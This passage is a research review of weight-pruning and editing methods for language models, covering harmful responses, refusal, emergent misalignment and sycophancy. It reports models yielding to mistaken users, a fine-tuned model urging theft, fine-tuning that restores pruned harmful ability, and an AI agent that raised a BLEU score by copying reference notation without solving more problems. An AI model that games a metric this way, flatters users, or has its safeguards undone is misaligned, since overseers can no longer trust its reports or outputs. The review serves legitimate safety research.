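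Orgad and colleagues also tested whether B-TAP could separate any ability from the rest of a model. They scored weights on the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions and repeated the procedure with many values of p and q. Harmfulness fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy in all three models, so they could not remove factual knowledge without also reducing harmfulness.

This comparison is uneven because harmful responses need facts and StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific information. A model that has lost its factual knowledge should therefore score lower even if the two abilities use different weights. Trivia also covers a very broad range of subjects. A narrow subject would be a fairer comparison, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues had some success in removing knowledge of single concepts such as golf. Orgad and colleagues accept that B-TAP might separate other abilities cleanly.

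Although the weights are few, they are spread through much of the network. In every model, zeroing only those in the first half of the layers, or only those in the second half, did not produce the full effect. In Llama, a band of 16 of the 32 layers did produce it, but no band of eight tested within those 16 came close. In the Qwen models, even the best band covering half the layers fell well short. A search for a single "harm layer" would therefore probably fail. Refusal, by comparison, depended on a much narrower band.

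### When the separation appears during training

Chat models usually go through pretraining on general text and then several stages of further training. OLMo-3-7B is useful for studying these stages because its developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from each one. The stages after pretraining are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers; direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

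Orgad and colleagues tried many B-TAP settings on the checkpoints and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness for a given loss of accuracy on TriviaQA. They used the harder condition only on checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning onwards.

| Checkpoint | Milder condition, loss of up to 5 points | Harder condition, loss of up to 5 points | Harder condition, loss of up to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
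| Base pretraining | 37.1% | – | – |
| Midtraining | 46.4% | – | – |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98.0% | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked well in the milder condition mainly because it raised the model's refusal rate from 46% to 96%. Without refusal, most of the benefit disappeared. After preference optimisation, the reduction in harmful responses persisted in the harder condition, so pruning must have impaired the responses themselves.

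Orgad and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which training first teaches the model to refuse and later concentrates what it needs for harmful responses into fewer weights. The results fit this account, but they come from one sequence of checkpoints, and each checkpoint also contains the effects of all the earlier training. The researchers say that a more controlled study would have to establish whether preference optimisation itself causes the change. The permitted losses are also substantial for this model. It answered only 43 to 45% of the trivia questions correctly before pruning, so a loss of five points is more than a tenth of its original score.

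Alternatively, the scores may become more accurate without the weights becoming more separate. Training against harmful responses makes those responses less likely, which could give larger gradients and a clearer ranking. B-TAP also takes its target examples from each model's own answers, so the examples may differ between checkpoints. Scoring every checkpoint on the same responses would remove that difference.

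The evidence from other models is mixed. In the milder condition, with a loss of up to 5 points allowed, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in the chat version of Llama and by 47.5% in its pretrained version. In Qwen-14B, the reductions were almost equal, at 96.3% and 93.5%. The pretrained Qwen model already refused 48% of the requests before pruning, and Orgad and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data included examples of refusals. In a chat version of Mistral-7B without explicit safety training, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 12.2% in the harder condition. Results also depended on model size. The Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion weights showed no useful separation, and the one with 7 billion showed it only with a considerable loss of general ability.

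### What the pruned models still know

Orgad and colleagues asked the pruned models whether requests were harmful and why, to test whether pruning had erased the models' knowledge or only suppressed its use. A model with no knowledge of malware would be unable to explain its dangers as well as unable to write it.

| Test | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen-14B, original | Qwen-14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
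| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations, from 1 to 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refusals when asked to explain | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

The first three rows show results with refusal bypassed. Without the bypass, the pruned models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful. The models mostly retain this knowledge, but an ordinary user would have trouble accessing it, which limits their value for content moderation.

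Llama and Qwen-14B could still explain most of the harms that pruning had made them worse at producing, so the edit did not erase the underlying knowledge. Orgad and colleagues describe recognition and explanation as largely intact, which is fair for Llama's explanations. However, Llama also began to label almost a third of harmless requests as harmful, and the quality of Qwen-14B's explanations fell by more than a point.

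In a second test, fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored part of their ability to write harmful responses. The size of this recovery depends on how it is measured. When asked for a tool that generates fake reviews, the original model wrote a full specification, while the pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored these responses 0.95 and 0.81, although the pruned model's answer was almost useless.

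Orgad and colleagues asked another language model to rate how much each response would help a malicious user, from 1 to 10. The median rating for the fine-tuned original models was 9. The fine-tuned pruned models had more responses rated 1 to 4, many of which had the format of a harmful answer but little content. Anyone who can fine-tune the pruned model can therefore quickly undo some of the protection, but apparently not all of it.

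### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen-14B suggested that a user who was tired of her husband should steal from him to gain leverage. If different kinds of harmful behaviour share weights, training that changes those weights for one kind could affect the others. Orgad and colleagues predicted that pruning the weights before fine-tuning would limit the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated situations.

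They used three sets of examples: bad medical advice, encouragement of extreme sports and risky financial advice. From each set, they used 1,000 examples to select weights with B-TAP and a separate 5,000 to fine-tune the model. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions in two formats. GPT-4o, a language model, scored each answer for coherence and alignment (the absence of harmful intent or advice). An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and was not about the subject of the fine-tuning.

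Pruning substantially reduced such answers. When the weights for bad medical advice were removed before fine-tuning, Qwen-14B suggested couples therapy instead. Removing random weights of the same size had no such effect. In most cases, pruning weights selected using one subject worked about as well when the model was fine-tuned on another.

The results are more convincing when the pruning and fine-tuning examples come from different subjects. Orgad and colleagues chose p and q to minimise the rate of emergent misalignment when both sets of examples came from the same subject. They probably made that choice using the same questions they later used for the results, since only eight were available, and this would make the same-subject results look better than they should. They did not tune p and q for each pair of different subjects.

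Pruning limited the spread of the behaviour without preventing the models from learning to give the bad advice. Failure to learn it would also have explained the reduced spread, so the fine-tuned models answered the same 1,000 questions used for pruning, and another language model scored how strongly each answer showed the trained behaviour. The fine-tuned models all scored high, with very small differences between pruned and unpruned ones, while models without fine-tuning averaged at most 0.54 out of 10.

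The weights behind harmful responses seem mostly different from those behind emergent misalignment. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind harmful responses and then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only in some cases and by much less. This limits the claim of a unified mechanism, since each behaviour appears to have its own set of shared weights. Pruning can also harm a model's other abilities. Qwen-14B's coding ability dropped significantly when the pruned weights were selected using the extreme-sports examples.

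### Pruning without gradients

Computing gradients for a large model takes a lot of memory. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids gradients by adapting Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input. The method first collects the model's own answers to many prompts and sorts them into safe and unsafe with a safety classifier. It then groups similar answers and keeps 32 representative safe answers and 32 representative unsafe ones, each limited to 50 tokens.

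Each weight receives a Wanda score on the unsafe answers and another on the safe ones, without counting the prompts. The method ranks weights by

I = S_unsafe / (S_safe + ε),

where ε is a small constant. As printed, the formula for S multiplies every weight in a matrix by the same number, which would give them all nearly the same ratio. The code presumably uses the ordinary version of Wanda, in which the multiplier depends on the input that the weight receives.

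Even then, the size of the weight almost cancels out of the ratio between its unsafe and safe scores. Suppose an input has a size of 6 on unsafe answers and 2 on safe ones. A weight of 2 scores 12 on unsafe answers and 4 on safe ones, and a weight of 0.01 scores 0.06 and 0.02, so both have a ratio of 3. The ranking therefore mostly selects inputs, and pruning removes most of the weights that receive them. The scores are also unsigned, like all Wanda scores.

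Si and colleagues remove weights in steps, each time pruning 10% of one component, such as an attention sublayer's output matrix, and then rescoring the model. They stop when 3% of all parameters are gone. The simple version prunes the component with the highest score at each step. A slower version, beam search, follows five partly pruned models at once and compares them by L, the loss on safe answers minus the loss on unsafe ones. A good candidate should have a low L, but Si and colleagues write that the search keeps the highest, which is probably an error in the text.

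The table gives the results for beam search on three language models and LLaVA, which also accepts images.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Refusals of harmless requests | Quality of ordinary answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small, 23B | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
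| LLaVA, 7B | 17.1% → 2.0% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |

Unsafe responses became rare, but Mistral-7B refused twice as many harmless requests as before, and the quality of ordinary answers fell in every model. Removing 3% of Mistral-7B in a single pass was much worse, leaving 11.2% of responses unsafe and reducing quality to 2.70. This favours pruning in steps, but the single pass also spread the removals evenly over all components, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rescoring between steps.

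A long prompt that told Mistral-7B to put safety first did better on two of the three measures, eliminating unsafe responses and keeping quality at 7.33, but the model refused 59.7% of harmless requests. The prompted model also took 231.5 milliseconds in the speed test, compared with 69.9 for the pruned model. The simple version of pruning needed a single run of 455 seconds and 18 gigabytes of memory.

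Si and colleagues removed a share of the weights about 6,000 times as large as Orgad and colleagues did. The models, tests and stopping rules all differ, so this ratio does not measure how much better gradients are. B-TAP also performed poorly on Mistral-7B, so part of the difference may come from the models. Si and colleagues found that their pruned models still recognised unsafe requests and became more likely to refuse them. Testing those models in Orgad and colleagues' harder condition would show how much of the improvement depends on refusal.

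Si and colleagues recommend their method as a lightweight way to make models safer in deployment. Orgad and colleagues use B-TAP, their pruning method, to study how a model produces harmful responses, and they state that they are not proposing it as a safety measure ready for deployment.

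## Pruning the weights behind sycophancy

After B-TAP pruning, Llama refused most harmless questions about money, a side effect close to the target behaviour. Shapira and colleagues found a similar problem when they used B-TAP to reduce factual sycophancy. The pruned models gave in to mistaken users less often, but also accepted fewer corrections from textbooks, experts and other reliable sources.

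Factual sycophancy occurs when a user states a mistaken belief without support and the model's answer moves closer to that belief than it otherwise would have been. It is a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process of revising answers using information in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues judge each revision by the support available at the time. By this standard, a model can reasonably repeat a rare error from a normally reliable textbook, but it should not adopt an unsupported guess, even one that turns out to be right.

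### Choosing a thousand weights

Shapira and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They started with multiple-choice questions on science and common sense that both models answered correctly, then added pressure from a user. In half of the examples, the user endorsed a wrong option, and in the other half, the user doubted the correct option without suggesting another. The pressure came either with the question or after the model's first answer. For each model, they collected 512 examples in which it abandoned the correct answer.

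The preservation set also had 512 examples: 256 general instructions with reference answers and 256 factual questions without any pressure. The researchers deliberately left out correct suggestions and claims from reliable sources to test whether weights selected only for sycophancy also affect useful updating.

In each weight matrix, they protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores. They converted the removal scores of the remaining weights to percentiles within each matrix. They then zeroed the 1,000 weights with the highest percentiles in the whole model, which is about one weight in ten million and fewer than a single matrix row contains.

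Because the method uses percentiles, it takes nearly the same share of weights from every matrix, an average of four or five from each of Llama's 224 matrices. The locations of the selected weights therefore can't show whether sycophancy depends mainly on a few layers. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* reports that it does in ten of eleven open models. Its edit shrinks the dominant direction of one feed-forward matrix and needs no contrasting examples, but strong versions reduce other abilities.

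### How often the models gave in

The answer-flip rate is the percentage of initially correct answers that the model abandons under pressure. The table gives this rate before and after pruning. All the questions are new, and those in the "new dataset" columns come from OpenBookQA, which was not used to select the weights.

| Pressure from the user | Llama, same datasets | Llama, new dataset | Qwen, same datasets | Qwen, new dataset |
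|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasings used to select weights | 57.4 → 37.5 | 58.9 → 39.0 | 51.3 → 29.4 | 52.4 → 31.7 |
| Close paraphrases | 57.6 → 40.3 | 58.7 → 41.9 | 50.6 → 27.9 | 53.8 → 29.0 |
| More natural phrasings | 54.2 → 35.7 | 56.5 → 38.6 | 53.5 → 31.6 | 54.7 → 33.6 |
| User hopes for a certain answer | 57.7 → 38.7 | 65.8 → 45.2 | 73.6 → 36.0 | 82.6 → 56.4 |
| User challenges the model's answer | 84.7 → 48.6 | 83.0 → 50.6 | 38.1 → 14.8 | 35.6 → 13.6 |
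| User offers an argument | 89.7 → 55.4 | 89.6 → 58.8 | 72.1 → 45.5 | 76.8 → 47.0 |

Pruning cut the sycophancy rate by 29 to 43% in Llama and by 32 to 62% in Qwen. The reduction was about as large on the new dataset as on the familiar ones, whereas pruning against harmful responses had worked much less well on new requests. But the pruned Llama still gave up more than a third of its correct answers in every condition.

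As a control, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same matrices. No flip rate changed by more than half a point, so the choice of weights mattered. But this control is as weak here as it was for harmful responses, and zeroing the next 1,000 weights in the ranking would be a stricter test.

They also tried a short system prompt asking the model to avoid being overly agreeable. In Llama, the prompt reduced sycophancy more than pruning did in every condition except when the user offered an argument. With the original phrasings, it reduced the flip rate to 21.8%. However, it also cut Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA from 62.4% to 37.2%. In Qwen, the prompt usually had little effect on sycophancy.

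Pruning did much less damage to general abilities. Average accuracy on twelve tests of reading, knowledge, learning from examples and programming fell from 64.8% to 64.4% in Llama and stayed at 57.4% in Qwen. The largest drop on any one test was 3.2 points in Llama and 3.7 in Qwen.

Two of these tests checked whether the models could still learn from examples in the prompt. They replaced category names with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so the model had to work out what the labels meant from the examples. Accuracy fell by at most 2 points in Llama and rose by 4 and 6 points in Qwen, all within noise for 100 questions per test. So the pruned models could still use new information in the prompt, at least to learn what labels mean.

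### Fewer useful corrections

Shapira and colleagues then tested the same pruned models on claims from reliable sources, including professors, textbooks, fact-checked encyclopedias and software tools. Some claims corrected a wrong answer and others contradicted a right one. Pruning made the models less likely to change their answers in nearly every condition, including when the source was right.

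They also measured each claim's effect on the model in log-odds. The log-odds of an option with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The table gives the rise in an option's log-odds when a claim endorses that option, and the fall in the log-odds of the model's answer when a claim casts doubt on that answer. Each cell shows the change before and after pruning.

| Claim in the prompt | Llama, user | Llama, reliable source | Qwen, user | Qwen, reliable source |
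|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the right answer when the model is wrong | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Doubts the model's wrong answer | 1.59 → 1.32 | 1.84 → 1.57 | 11.71 → 7.63 | 17.20 → 11.29 |
| Endorses a wrong answer when the model is right | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Doubts the model's right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 4.24 → 3.68 | 14.05 → 8.53 | 22.61 → 13.43 |

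To see what these numbers mean for an answer, suppose Llama gets one question right and another wrong. On the first, a user endorses a wrong option to which the model gives a probability of 2%. On the second, a textbook endorses the right option, which also has a probability of 2%. In both cases, the odds start at 1 to 49. Applying Llama's average movements gives these results:

| Claim | Original model: odds multiplied by | Original model: new probability | Pruned model: odds multiplied by | Pruned model: new probability |
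|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong option | 268 | 85% | 38 | 43% |
| Textbook endorses the right option | 464 | 90% | 17 | 26% |

The original model accepts both claims. The pruned model probably keeps its right answer to the first question, as the editor intended, but probably also keeps its wrong answer to the second.

Ideally, pruning would reduce the effect of the user's wrong suggestions without changing the effect of the source's correct ones. In Llama, it reduced the effect of the source's correct suggestions by 53% and that of the user's wrong ones by only 35%. Qwen did better, with a 25% reduction for the source's correct suggestions and 42% for the user's wrong ones. Llama also became worse at distinguishing reliable sources from users. When the suggestion was wrong, the source moved the original model by 0.90 more than the user did, but moved the pruned model by only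 0.25 more.

In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of endorsing an option by 35 to 53%, but the effect of doubting an answer by only 11 to 17%. Some of the pruned weights may therefore help the model adopt whichever option is endorsed in the prompt. Qwen does not show this pattern, since pruning reduced the effect of doubting an answer by 34 to 41%.

### How many weights the two behaviours share

Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using 512 examples in which the claims came from reliable sources, not users. The preservation set and the number of selected weights stayed the same.

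| Overlap with the 1,000 weights selected for sycophancy | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Selection repeated with new sycophancy examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Selection from reliable-source examples | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| Selection from trivia questions without claims | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The first row shows the highest overlap to expect in practice, because even two selections for the same behaviour do not agree completely. The overlap with reliable-source updating is about a third, a little under half of that maximum. The trivia result makes it unlikely that the shared weights are just the ones needed to recall facts.

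The trivia control doesn't rule out a shared format as the cause of the overlap. The other two selections used multiple-choice questions with a comment about one option, while the trivia questions had open answers and no comments. Weights that process such comments could appear in both sets even if they have little to do with trusting a source. A closer control would use multiple-choice questions that mention an option for some irrelevant reason.

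### Other evidence of the trade-off

The two behaviours also go together in unpruned models. Shapira and colleagues tested how often models adopted a suggestion that contradicted their first answer, with half of the suggestions correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% from a reliable source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A system prompt against sycophancy that mentioned only the user also made models less likely to adopt the source's suggestions.

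Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off with training instead of pruning. They used direct preference optimisation to teach four open models to keep correct answers under pressure, and reported results on four datasets. The models yielded to pressure less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became worse at correcting its mistakes when given evidence. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points and evidence-based correction fell by 53.7.

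Ma and colleagues then trained the models on both goals at once. In 7 of the 16 combinations, at least one measure still improved while another got worse. Making useful updating an explicit training goal therefore helped but did not reliably protect it.

They also ranked feed-forward neurons by their contribution to each behaviour. Depending on the model and dataset, 38 to 90% of the top 50 neurons were the same for both behaviours. Some of these shared neurons may help produce any answer to the question, because the rankings measured effects on the same choice between a right and a wrong answer. In three of the four models, the highest-ranked neurons were most common in the final layer, where such general-purpose neurons would be likely to appear.

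### What a target description leaves out

These results expose a problem for methods that start from a written description. Someone who writes "do not defer to the user" probably wants the model to resist unsupported claims but still accept good corrections. The description leaves out the second part and does not cover a user who quotes a textbook. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem in MetaEdit's safety description by telling the model to keep answering harmless requests. Their opposite description, which relaxes refusal, does not specify any behaviour to preserve.

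A fuller description for sycophancy might be "keep a correct answer when the user disagrees without evidence, but change a wrong answer when a reliable source corrects it". Better wording can help a method avoid weights that support both behaviours, but zeroing a shared weight affects both, however the description is worded.

The preservation set had the same gap. It included ordinary factual answers, and the pruned models still did well on factual tests, but it included no corrections. The obvious next experiment is to add corrections from reliable sources to the preservation set and repeat the pruning. If this spared all the weights shared with updating on reliable sources, about 390 of Llama's 1,000 would stay. Testing the new selection would show how much sycophancy a more careful edit can remove.

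A target can also cover too much. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers use "sycophancy" for behaviours as different as accepting a false claim, praising the user too much and withholding criticism, and that remedies for one form often fail on another. Shapira and colleagues' pruning is an example, because it did not reliably reduce other forms of sycophancy:

| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
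|---|---|---|
| Overly positive feedback on the user's work | 49.4 → 49.9 | 42.2 → 47.9 |
| Excessive validation in answers to open questions | 93.7 → 92.7 | 96.3 → 94.7 |
| Adopting the user's view of a subjective situation | 91.0 → 91.0 | 95.0 → 98.0 |
| Reversing a moral judgement under pressure | 33.0 → 28.0 | 54.0 → 52.0 |

The changes went in both directions, and most were small. Random pruning alone raised Llama's feedback score from 49.4 to 54.5, so a difference of five points on that measure means little. Anyone editing weights to remove flattery would therefore need to target it separately and test the result on examples of it.

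## How much behaviour changes per weight removed

Llama gave in to mistaken users about a third less often after Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 of its weights. Qwen3-14B's refusal rate rose by six points after Chen and colleagues zeroed 0.5% of its eligible rows. These figures don't show that the first edit is more efficient, because one budget is a number of weights and the other is a percentage of rows. Even after conversion to the same unit, the number of weights is a poor measure of how much an edit changes a model.

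### Converting rows into weights

In Qwen3-14B, rows in the last matrix of a feed-forward sublayer have 17,408 weights, and all other eligible rows have 5,120. The table shows the number of eligible rows and weights in one layer.

| Matrices | Rows | Weights per row | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query and output | 10,240 | 5,120 | 52.4 million |
| Attention: key and value | 2,048 | 5,120 | 10.5 million |
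| Feed-forward: first two | 34,816 | 5,120 | 178.3 million |
| Feed-forward: last | 5,120 | 17,408 | 89.1 million |
| Total | 52,224 | | 330.3 million |

Chen and colleagues do not state these dimensions, but 40 such layers have exactly the 2,088,960 eligible rows they report. Those rows contain 13.2 billion weights.

The 10,445 rows that MetaEdit zeroed contain between 53 million weights, if all the rows are narrow, and 182 million, if all are wide, or 0.4% to 1.4% of the eligible weights. If the rows came evenly from all the matrices, the total would be about 66 million. The true total may be higher than that, because the second stage of selection sums products over each whole row, and wide rows can reach more negative sums.

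Even with its smallest budget of 209 rows, MetaEdit removes more than a million weights. The edits for mathematics and tool use shifted 2,089 rows, or 11 to 36 million weights.

MetaEdit's largest budget is at least 1,300 times the roughly 40,000 individual weights that B-TAP removed from Llama, and at least 53,000 times the budget in the sycophancy experiment.

### The experiments side by side

The table adds three experiments from earlier sections. The weight count for the heads is an estimate based on about 410,000 weights per head in GPT-2-XL.

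| Study | Unit | Weights changed | Data used to choose them | Effect | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, refusal | Row | 53–182 million (0.4–1.4% of those eligible) | A written description | Refusals: 57.9% → 64.1% | Random rows, no exact rate given |
| Orgad and colleagues, Llama | Single weight | About 40,000 (0.0005%) | 412 harmful and 412 ordinary responses | Harmfulness on new requests: 0.67 → 0.35 | No change |
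| Shapira and colleagues, Llama | Single weight | 1,000 (0.00001%) | 512 sycophantic and 512 other responses | Answers abandoned: 57.4% → 37.5% | 57.4% |
| Model Surgery, LLaMA2-7B | Row | 67 million (1%) | Labelled comments | Toxicity on ToxiGen: 79.1% → 39.9% | 74.5% |
| ConceptPrune, ten objects | Single weight | 0.12% of the model | Prompts with and without the name | Object recognised: 78.2% → 1.8% | None in the main results |
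| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, GPT-2-XL | Attention head | About 300 million (a fifth) | General text | Memorised sequences: 5,540 → 473 | 330 |

Dividing the effect by the number of weights does not give a meaningful comparison of the two methods. Sycophancy fell by about 20 percentage points per thousand weights, while refusal rose by at most 0.0001 points per thousand, a difference of more than 100,000 times. However, Chen and colleagues measured refusal by counting stock refusal phrases, whereas Shapira and colleagues measured sycophancy by counting abandoned answers to multiple-choice questions. The models also differed in size, training and how often they showed the behaviour to begin with.

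None of these experiments looked for the smallest set of weights that produces the effect. Shapira and colleagues fixed the number at 1,000. MetaEdit has to remove at least one row of 5,120 weights, even if only a few of them matter. The counts therefore show that the sets removed were large enough, but much smaller ones might also have worked.

A fairer comparison would apply every method to the same model, test the edited models on the same prompts, and compare them at the same loss of general ability. Someone who wants a model to stop flattering users has little reason to care whether the edit removes a thousand weights or a million, as long as the model can still do things like arithmetic.

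### One weight can be enough

Pruning a very small fraction of weights can still wreck a whole model, because removing a single important weight, called a super weight, is enough to do so. *Superweight surgery*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes zeroing one known super weight in an early feed-forward layer of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. Perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 17.4 to 2,884.3, so the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens fell by a factor of about 166.

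If a method for removing insults selected this weight, the insults would stop after pruning only about one in a billion weights. A random control would not expose the problem, because an editor who zeroes 1,000 of ten billion weights at random has a one in ten million chance of hitting one particular weight, so the randomly pruned model would almost certainly work normally. Comparing chosen weights with random ones therefore shows that the chosen ones matter, but they could matter for everything the model does.

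Only tests of other abilities can distinguish these cases. Shapira and colleagues ran such tests and found that average accuracy hardly changed, so a super weight cannot explain their result.

The post also gives a reason not to treat an important weight as the place where an ability is stored. Its author trained a small patch that recovered about 93% of the damaged model's lost performance by spreading the repair over other weights, without restoring the original one.

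At the other extreme, removing many weights can change little. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to prune Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, without lowering its score on differential equations. In two runs, the agent removed 12.5% and 15% of the feed-forward neurons, or about 145 and 173 million weights. On new second-order equations, the pruned models' share of correct solutions stayed within about six percentage points of the original's. The two runs removed almost entirely different neurons, with only 86 in common out of more than 30,000 in each.

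### Edits made by AI agents

Koltcov and colleagues wanted to check a claim from a 2026 blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They say that in the post, a leading language model analysed the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often got stuck repeating itself while reasoning, and changed 131,072 of them, about 0.016% of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500 reportedly rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The problems used to find the edit were separate from the final tests, so overfitting is not an obvious concern. But the study did not compare the edit with a random one of the same size. A model that loops may never state its answer, so anything that breaks the loop could raise accuracy a lot. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether this specific edit was necessary or whether many others of the same size would have worked.

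Koltcov and colleagues gave their own agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same limit of 131,072 weights. The agent had to raise the mathematics model's BLEU score on second-order differential equations without lowering it on two other types. It could evaluate its edits up to 50 times on a set of 150 problems.

BLEU measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. It splits both into small parts, such as numbers, letters and symbols, and computes

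BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼,

where pₙ is the share of sequences of n consecutive parts in the answer that also occur in the reference. BP is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is x^{2}+C and the model writes x^2+C, which is the same formula typed differently. All five parts of the answer occur in the reference, so p₁ is 1. Only two of its four pairs, "x^" and "+C", occur there, so p₂ is 0.5. None of the longer sequences match, so p₃ and p₄ would be zero without a small correction that keeps the score above zero. Even with the correction, the answer gets a very low score.

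The agent found this weakness in all three runs. It edited the weights so that the model wrote formulas in the style of the references, for example with braces around subscripts. The table gives results on the 150 problems, 50 of each type.

| Change | Weights changed | BLEU, second-order | BLEU, polynomial | Correct, second-order | Correct, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.461 | 0.363 | 88% | 92% |
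| Agent, run 1 | 98,304 | 0.590 | 0.589 | 80% | 92% |
| Agent, run 2 | 3,072 | 0.571 | 0.886 | 84% | 100% |
| Agent, run 3 | 130,335 | 0.551 | 0.884 | 84% | 96% |
| Random columns, same layers as run 1 | 98,304 | 0.463–0.468 | 0.361–0.364 | 82–86% | 92% |
| Columns from run 1, random direction | 98,304 | 0.457 | 0.359 | 90% | 88% |
| Style instruction in the prompt | 0 | 0.450 | 0.329 | 82% | 88% |

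The random edits hardly changed BLEU, so the agent's results depended on the specific edits it made. The second random control changed the same weights as run 1 by the same amount, but in a random direction. It had no benefit, so run 1's benefit depended on the direction of the change. MetaEdit's tool-use edit has no such control.

Koltcov and colleagues tested what the agent had changed by substituting each solution back into its equation and checking whether the two sides agreed. This check accepts a correct solution in any notation, and the agent never received its results. On 119 new second-order equations, the edited models solved 76 to 83% correctly, compared with 81% for the original. BLEU rose by 0.11 to 0.15 on the same equations, so the edits had made the answers look more like the references without making more of them correct.

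Koltcov and colleagues also rewrote the reference answers for the third type of equation in a different notation. This reduced one pruned model's drop in BLEU from 0.059 to 0.003, although its answers had not changed.

In these runs, the number of weights changed did not predict the effect, even within a single model and a single measure. Run 3 changed 42 times as many weights as run 2, but the gains on new problems were similar (0.110 and 0.133 for second-order equations, and 0.534 and 0.531 for polynomial ones).

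The same kinds of control can also provide evidence in favour of an edit. In a second task, the agent had to improve how well the model classified the emotion in short online comments. The measure was macro-F1, which averages a score combining precision and recall across seven categories. On new comments, macro-F1 rose from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451.

The original model named one of the seven categories in only 39% of its answers, so the edit might just have taught it the right format. A control edit that only pushed the model to name a category raised that share to 100% but left macro-F1 at 0.101. An edit with random directions scored 0.103. The agent's edit had therefore made the model better at choosing the category. When Koltcov and colleagues used ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to set new values for the rows the agent had chosen, macro-F1 reached 0.424. The agent's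 main contribution was probably choosing which rows to change.

### What to report about an edit

Anyone who claims to have removed or strengthened a behaviour by changing weights should at least report results for several edit sizes, a random control, and an edit towards the opposite target. They should also report results on harmless prompts close to the target and on a measure not used to make the edit.

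A single budget can hide both a threshold and a side effect. Koltcov and colleagues multiplied the changes from run 1 by different strengths:

| Strength | BLEU, second-order | BLEU, polynomial | Correct, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 0.363 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.373 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 0.594 | 0.384 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.589 | 80% |
| 1.25 | 0.578 | 0.938 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.542 | 0.942 | 40% |

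Testing an edit at only one strength, or with only one metric, can be misleading. At half strength, the edit appears to do almost nothing for polynomial equations. At a strength of 1.5, the BLEU results are excellent, but correct second-order solutions fall by more than half. Pruning studies can reduce this risk by varying the number of weights removed and publishing the exact result for each. Chen and colleagues tested four pruning fractions for refusal but give exact rates for only one.

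The random control should match the real edit in everything except the choice of weights. Shapira and colleagues divided the weights of each matrix into ten groups by size, then randomly drew as many weights from each group as the real edit had used. Several draws are better than one, because chosen weights that were no better than random would still beat all of three random sets one time in four, and all of 19 sets one time in 20. Three draws can be enough when the random results are close together and far from the real one, as they were for BLEU.

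The random edits also show how much the results vary by chance. The share of correct second-order solutions ranged from 82 to 90% across them, so run 1's 80% is only one problem out of 50 below that range.

Random pruning can do serious damage when it removes many weights, so comparing a pruned model only with the original is not enough. Removing a random 5% of the mathematics model's feed-forward neurons, about 58 million weights, cut its correct second-order solutions from 88% to 48%. MetaEdit removed a similar or larger number of weights, though from a model nine times the size.

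Editing towards the opposite target helps show whether general damage explains the result, provided the editor fixes the sign of the score in advance. Orgad and colleagues' reverse-sign test served the same purpose.

The harmless prompts should resemble those that trigger the target behaviour, because B-TAP and the sycophancy edit both had side effects on similar prompts that standard tests missed. The natural choice for refusal is a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and for flattery, work that deserves praise.

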